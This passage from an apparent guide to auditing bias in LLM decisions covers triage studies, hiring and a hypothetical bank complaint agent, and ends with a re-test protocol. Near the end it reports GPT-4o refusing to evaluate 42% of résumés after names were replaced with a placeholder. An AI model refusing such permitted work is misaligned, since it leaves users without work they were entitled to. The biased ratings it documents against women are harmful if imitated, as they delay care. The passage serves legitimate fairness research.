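*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested all three on emergency triage, in which a nurse rates each arriving patient from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). Young and Matthews built 9,368 short case files from a Boston hospital's records, with each patient's age, gender, complaint, vital signs and medication. The records contained no names, so they added first names that fitted the patient's gender and race. They then made a second version of 9,346 files, changing only the gender and name. The other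 22 files concerned sex-linked conditions such as pregnancy. Five models rated every version under four sets of instructions, producing 374,275 ratings.

### The gap before any correction

With plain instructions, changing the gender and name changed the rating in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs:

| Model | Flip rate | Flips against women for each flip against men | Net gap against women |
|---|---|---|---|
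| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 points |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 points |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 points |

A flip against women is a pair in which the woman got the less urgent rating. The net gap, calculated here from the other two columns, is the share of pairs that flipped against women minus the share that flipped against men.

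DeepSeek has the clearest gap. It rated the woman less urgent about twice as often as it rated the man less urgent. For chest pain, it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10. The small gaps for GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral could be due to chance. Nemotron's net gap is about as large as Gemini's, in the opposite direction, because it changed so many ratings, even though its ratio is nearly balanced.

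Young and Matthews also checked calibration by comparing the ratings with what happened to the real patients. At each of DeepSeek's five levels, the shares of women and men the hospital admitted differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. DeepSeek had the largest gap against women of any model in the study, but one of the two smallest calibration gaps.

A hypothetical example shows how a model can make some women wait longer while its calibration barely changes. Suppose a model puts 50 women at level 2, of whom the hospital admits 58%, and 50 at level 3, of whom it admits 43%. If the model then moves 4 borderline women, each with a 50% chance of admission, from level 2 to level 3, the admission rates become 58.7% at level 2 and 43.5% at level 3. Both rates change by less than 1 percentage point, but 4 of the 100 women now wait longer. A re-audit that checked only calibration could therefore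 approve a correction that had done nothing.

### Finding the part of the file responsible

Developers can choose a correction more sensibly if they know which cue causes the gap. Young and Matthews changed the gender and the name separately for two models:

| What changed | DeepSeek: flips against women per flip against men | Gemini: flips against women per flip against men |
|---|---|---|
| Name and stated gender | 2.15 | 1.34 |
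| Stated gender only | 1.57 | 1.00 |
| Name only, within the same gender | 1.02 | 0.82 |

For DeepSeek, the stated gender alone produced much of the imbalance, so deleting only the name would probably leave a gap. For Gemini, changing only the name or only the stated gender did not put women at a disadvantage, and Young and Matthews conclude that its bias comes from the combination of the two.

The evidence for Gemini is weaker than it looks. The name-only test replaced names with others of the same gender, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, so it doesn't show the effect of putting a man's name on a woman's file. Changing each cue separately changed 18% to 19% of Gemini's ratings, compared with 11.7% when both cues changed. This difference may be partly because the separate tests ran on a different hosting service from the original ratings. DeepSeek's tests all ran on one service.

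*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) extends the one-change-at-a-time approach to facts such as how a child arrived at the hospital and how crowded the department was. The bank could do the same with the customer's name, email address and neighbourhood.

### What the three corrections did

Each cell below gives the flip rate and then the net gap against women:

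| Model | Told to be fair | Told to reason step by step | Name, age and gender hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.3%, 4.1 points | 57.5%, 8.6 points | 11.9%, 0.0 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7%, 0.6 points | 11.6%, 0.0 points | 0.5%, 0.0 points |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 38.1%, −4.2 points | 46.9%, −3.5 points | 4.8%, 0.0 points |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 34.3%, 0.8 points | 46.9%, 0.9 points | 13.5%, −0.5 points |
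| Nemotron-3-Super | 48.9%, −1.0 points | 63.9%, −3.4 points | 63.5%, −0.3 points |

#### Fairness instructions

The fairness instruction told the models to consider only clinical severity and to ignore the patient's age, gender, race and name. It reduced Gemini's net gap from 1.7 points to 0.6 with no loss of accuracy, but had almost no effect on DeepSeek.

GPT-4.1-Nano had almost no gap before the instruction, which produced a gap of 4.2 points against men. Young and Matthews suggest that such instructions can draw a model's attention to the attributes it should ignore, which is plausible for GPT-4.1-Nano. Mistral's extra flips went almost equally in both directions, so its ratings may simply have become less stable. Repeated runs of identical files under the same instruction would have helped settle this.

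In two other studies, fairness instructions did not meaningfully reduce bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) had five models score 60 Japanese résumés under male and female names. The models scored women about 0.16 points higher on a 10-point scale, and telling them to disregard name and gender made no meaningful difference overall. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested a team of AI agents that divide the work of writing software. Adding fairness instructions to every agent's role raised the team's bias score from 24.5% to 31.1%.

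#### Step-by-step reasoning

Telling the five models to reason first lowered each one's agreement with the hospital's own ratings. Young and Matthews measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The smallest drop was Mistral's, from 0.50 to 0.37. Gemini's score fell from 0.60 to 0.01 because it put 93% of patients at level 1.

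Gemini's net gap of zero under this instruction is not evidence of fairness, because a model that rates nearly everyone as an emergency can't favour men or women by much. A software error could produce a similar pattern, since the rating came at the end of a response with a length limit and might have been cut off. An auditor who sees this pattern should read some of the responses.

After the correction, DeepSeek flipped in 57.5% of pairs, up from 12.0%, and the net gap nearly doubled. This result could mislead an auditor in a different way, because the ratio of flips fell from 2.15 to 1.35, which looks like an improvement.

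In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) tested three models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. The models predicted from short profiles whether people earned over $50,000, would reoffend or would default on a credit card. The researchers changed only the person's sex or race in each profile, then compared each model's normal answers with those it gave when forced to skip the reasoning.

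| | Same answer with reasoning | Different answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer without reasoning | 37,208 pairs | 3,508 pairs |
| Different answers without reasoning | 620 pairs | 68 pairs |

Reasoning raised the overall flip rate from 1.7% to 8.6%, and the rate rose in all nine combinations of model and task. Reasoning resolved 90% of the 688 existing flips but created new ones in 8.6% of the 40,716 pairs that had agreed, which is more than five new flips for each one resolved.

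Not all of these flips are evidence of bias against one group. The created flips split 1,638 to 1,870, and the difference between groups grew in some combinations and shrank in others. The clearest exception was one model's predictions of reoffending. In 269 flips it predicted that only the non-white version would reoffend, and in 82 that only the white version would. Pan and colleagues removed random sampling by always taking the model's most likely next word, but they don't report a control with neutral edits, and a long chain of reasoning might also reach a different answer when a word is replaced with a synonym.

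The models also gave these answers with high confidence. In the pairs that got different answers only after the model reasoned, the average difference in the probability of a "yes" rose from 2 percentage points to 84. A bank that sent only uncertain cases to its staff would miss most of these pairs.

Reasoning can help in other settings. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving models worked examples of reasoning reduced bias in the code they wrote. The bank would have to test whether reasoning helps its own agent on its own task.

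#### Hiding the attributes

Hiding name, age and gender cut Gemini's flip rate from 11.7% to 0.5%. When Young and Matthews had Gemini rate 499 unaltered files twice, 2 ratings (0.4%) changed, so the remaining flips are about what chance would produce.

This result was guaranteed for any model as consistent as Gemini. With those details gone, the two versions of a file are identical, so a flip can only be random. The matched pairs confirm that the software removed the details, but they can't show whether the model responds to other signs of gender, because those signs are the same in both versions.

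The hidden condition is more useful as a measure of noise. DeepSeek gave different ratings to 11.9% of identical pairs, almost the same as its flip rate when the gender and name changed. Its original flip rate is therefore not evidence of bias, though the direction of its flips is still evidence. Mistral and Nemotron changed their ratings more often on identical files than on files with different genders. Because all five models had flip rates above 5%, Young and Matthews conclude that all five respond to gender, but the flip rates don't support that conclusion for DeepSeek, Mistral or Nemotron. The comparison is approximate because removing age may make ratings less stable.

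In another test, Young and Matthews hid the name and gender but restored the age. DeepSeek's ratio was 1.25, compared with 1.00 when age was hidden too. This doesn't establish their conclusion that age carries part of DeepSeek's bias against women. Both versions of a file give the same age, so hiding the name and gender would again make them identical. The ratio of 1.25 comes from comparing the new ratings with those of the original files, which still showed the name and gender, so it may reflect bias in the original ratings.

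Hiding information also removes details that matter to the decision, such as a patient's age in triage. Agreement with the hospital's ratings fell only from 0.60 to 0.58 for Gemini, but from 0.54 to 0.45 for DeepSeek and from 0.44 to 0.21 for Nemotron. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) reports that neutralising the wording that hints at gender likewise hides some of a candidate's merits, and that a classifier could still predict gender better than chance afterwards.

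### Why hiding is harder for an agent

A triage model reads one file, which the hospital can edit beforehand, but an agent keeps collecting text as it works. If the bank removes the customer's name from a complaint, the name can still reach the complaint agent through the account lookup, an uploaded bank statement, the signature on the customer's reply or the agent's own stored notes.

Take the version of the agent that refunds group B customers 5 points less often at every history, which had a total refund gap of 13 points. Suppose the bank hides names in the complaint and the account record, and the agent then treats everyone as it used to treat group A. It asks 20% of customers for documents, and every document shows the customer's name. The refund rates become:

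Group A: 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.82

Group B: 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.81

The overall gap has fallen from 13 points to 1, but customers in group B who send documents still have a refund rate 5 points lower. Xu and colleagues found the same kind of averaging in their chest X-ray agents, where overall gaps in accuracy were smaller than the worst gaps for individual tools.

A name can also affect later decisions through the agent's summaries. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) finds that changing the name on a résumé can change how favourably a model summarises it, and links these differences to later disagreements about whom to hire. If the complaint agent writes a summary before the software hides the name, deleting the name from the summary won't undo its effect on the tone.

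Other details can reveal a person's group even without a name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models anonymous résumés for jobs in Singapore. The résumés differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models could identify ethnicity and gender with high accuracy, and languages alone were enough for ethnicity. They tended to favour résumés with details associated with Chinese and white men. The researchers chose stereotypical details, so the signals in ordinary résumés may be weaker.

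An agent's tool calls can also reveal facts about the user. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models guess 17 facts about invented users from records of an agent's tool calls, without the conversation. The models got 26% right, compared with 18% without a record and 33% with linked records from four kinds of task. The gain is modest, but the complaint agent would also see the conversation.

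An agent can also infer the wrong group. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed messages in which users described themselves. A model that read the rest classified half of the women as men, partly because it associated technical subjects with men. The first 5% of a history contained most of what the model could learn about gender. If the complaint agent made similar errors, an audit based on customers' actual gender could understate how much the agent responds to the gender it perceives.

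None of these studies shows that an agent will use every clue it can detect. An auditor can test which clues it uses by keeping the names hidden and varying one remaining clue at a time, such as the neighbourhood or a payment to a women's clinic. Zhang (2026) did this in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* with 32 details about patients, each worded both positively and negatively. Mentioning certain details tended to change the models' assessment of how ill a patient was, whichever wording Zhang used.

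The auditor should also search for the customer's name in everything the agent received at each step. Rewriting all complaints in one standard style would also hide dialect, but it would add the instability between rewrites that Priest measured.

### A re-test protocol

The bank should decide how small a gap has to be before it counts as removed, then:

1. Run the old and new versions of the agent on the original matched sets, from the first message to the final outcome.
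2. Repeat the test on new complaints that the developers have not seen.
3. Check that the new version still responds to relevant facts.
4. Compare every type of action, along with the final outcome.
5. Repeat the test whenever the model, instructions, tools or hosting service change.

#### The original matched sets

The auditor tests the original and corrected agents on the same complaints and names, so a change in the gap can't come from a change in the cases. Each case has to be run again from the start, because the corrected agent will ask different questions and create different histories. Each version also needs its own repeated runs, since a correction can change the noise as well as the gap.

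A gap may remain after a correction even if it is no longer statistically significant. Suppose the corrected agent asks for documents at random in 30% of cases, whatever the name. With 100 complaints, each run once under each name, the margin of error on the gap is about 13 percentage points either way. An auditor who measured no gap still couldn't rule out one of 10 points. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,800 complaints. The auditor can also plant a gap of known size, as Morla and colleagues did with their benchmark, to confirm that the test would detect it.

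#### New cases

Developers usually try several corrections and keep the one that performs best, so its measured result overstates how well it works. Suppose they try five instructions, none of which has any effect, and each measured gap has a standard error of 2 points. The smallest of the five measurements will be about 2.3 points below the true gap on average. Testing the chosen instruction again on new complaints removes this bias, because the chance error in the first measurement doesn't affect the second.

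Some of the new cases should also word the question differently. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tested eight models on questions with opposite wordings, such as whether men are more rational and whether women are more emotional. Existing fairness prompts generally lowered the average bias but often left a large difference in bias between the two wordings. The bank's auditor could ask the agent whether to grant the refund in one test and whether to reject it in another.

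#### Relevant facts

Gemini's collapse to level 1 shows why a re-test needs positive controls, such as the bank statement that proves the charge was wrong. If the auditor also tests a statement that proves the charge was right, the gap between the two refund rates should be as large as it was before the correction. Subtler cases, such as a statement that supports only half of the claim, would help detect an agent that now responds only to obvious evidence.

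#### Every type of action

Removing a gap from one action can move it to another. Earlier, a version of the complaint agent turned away 5 of every 100 customers in group A and 15 in group B. Suppose the bank tells it not to turn people away because of their names, and the results change like this:

| | Group A before | Group B before | Group A after | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned away | 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
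| Sent to the fraud team | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Handled normally | 93 | 83 | 93 | 83 |

A re-test that measured only refusals would show no disparity. But the agent now sends the same ten extra customers to the fraud team, and some of them may end up with frozen accounts.

A correction can also introduce a problem that affects everyone. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced the names on résumés with a placeholder, nearly all of the gender gap in scores disappeared. But GPT-4o then refused to evaluate 42% of the candidates, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter. An audit that compared only the scores would have missed these refusals.

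Testing more actions produces more false alarms. The auditor can correct for this, or use the first set of cases to find suspicious actions and the new cases to confirm them.
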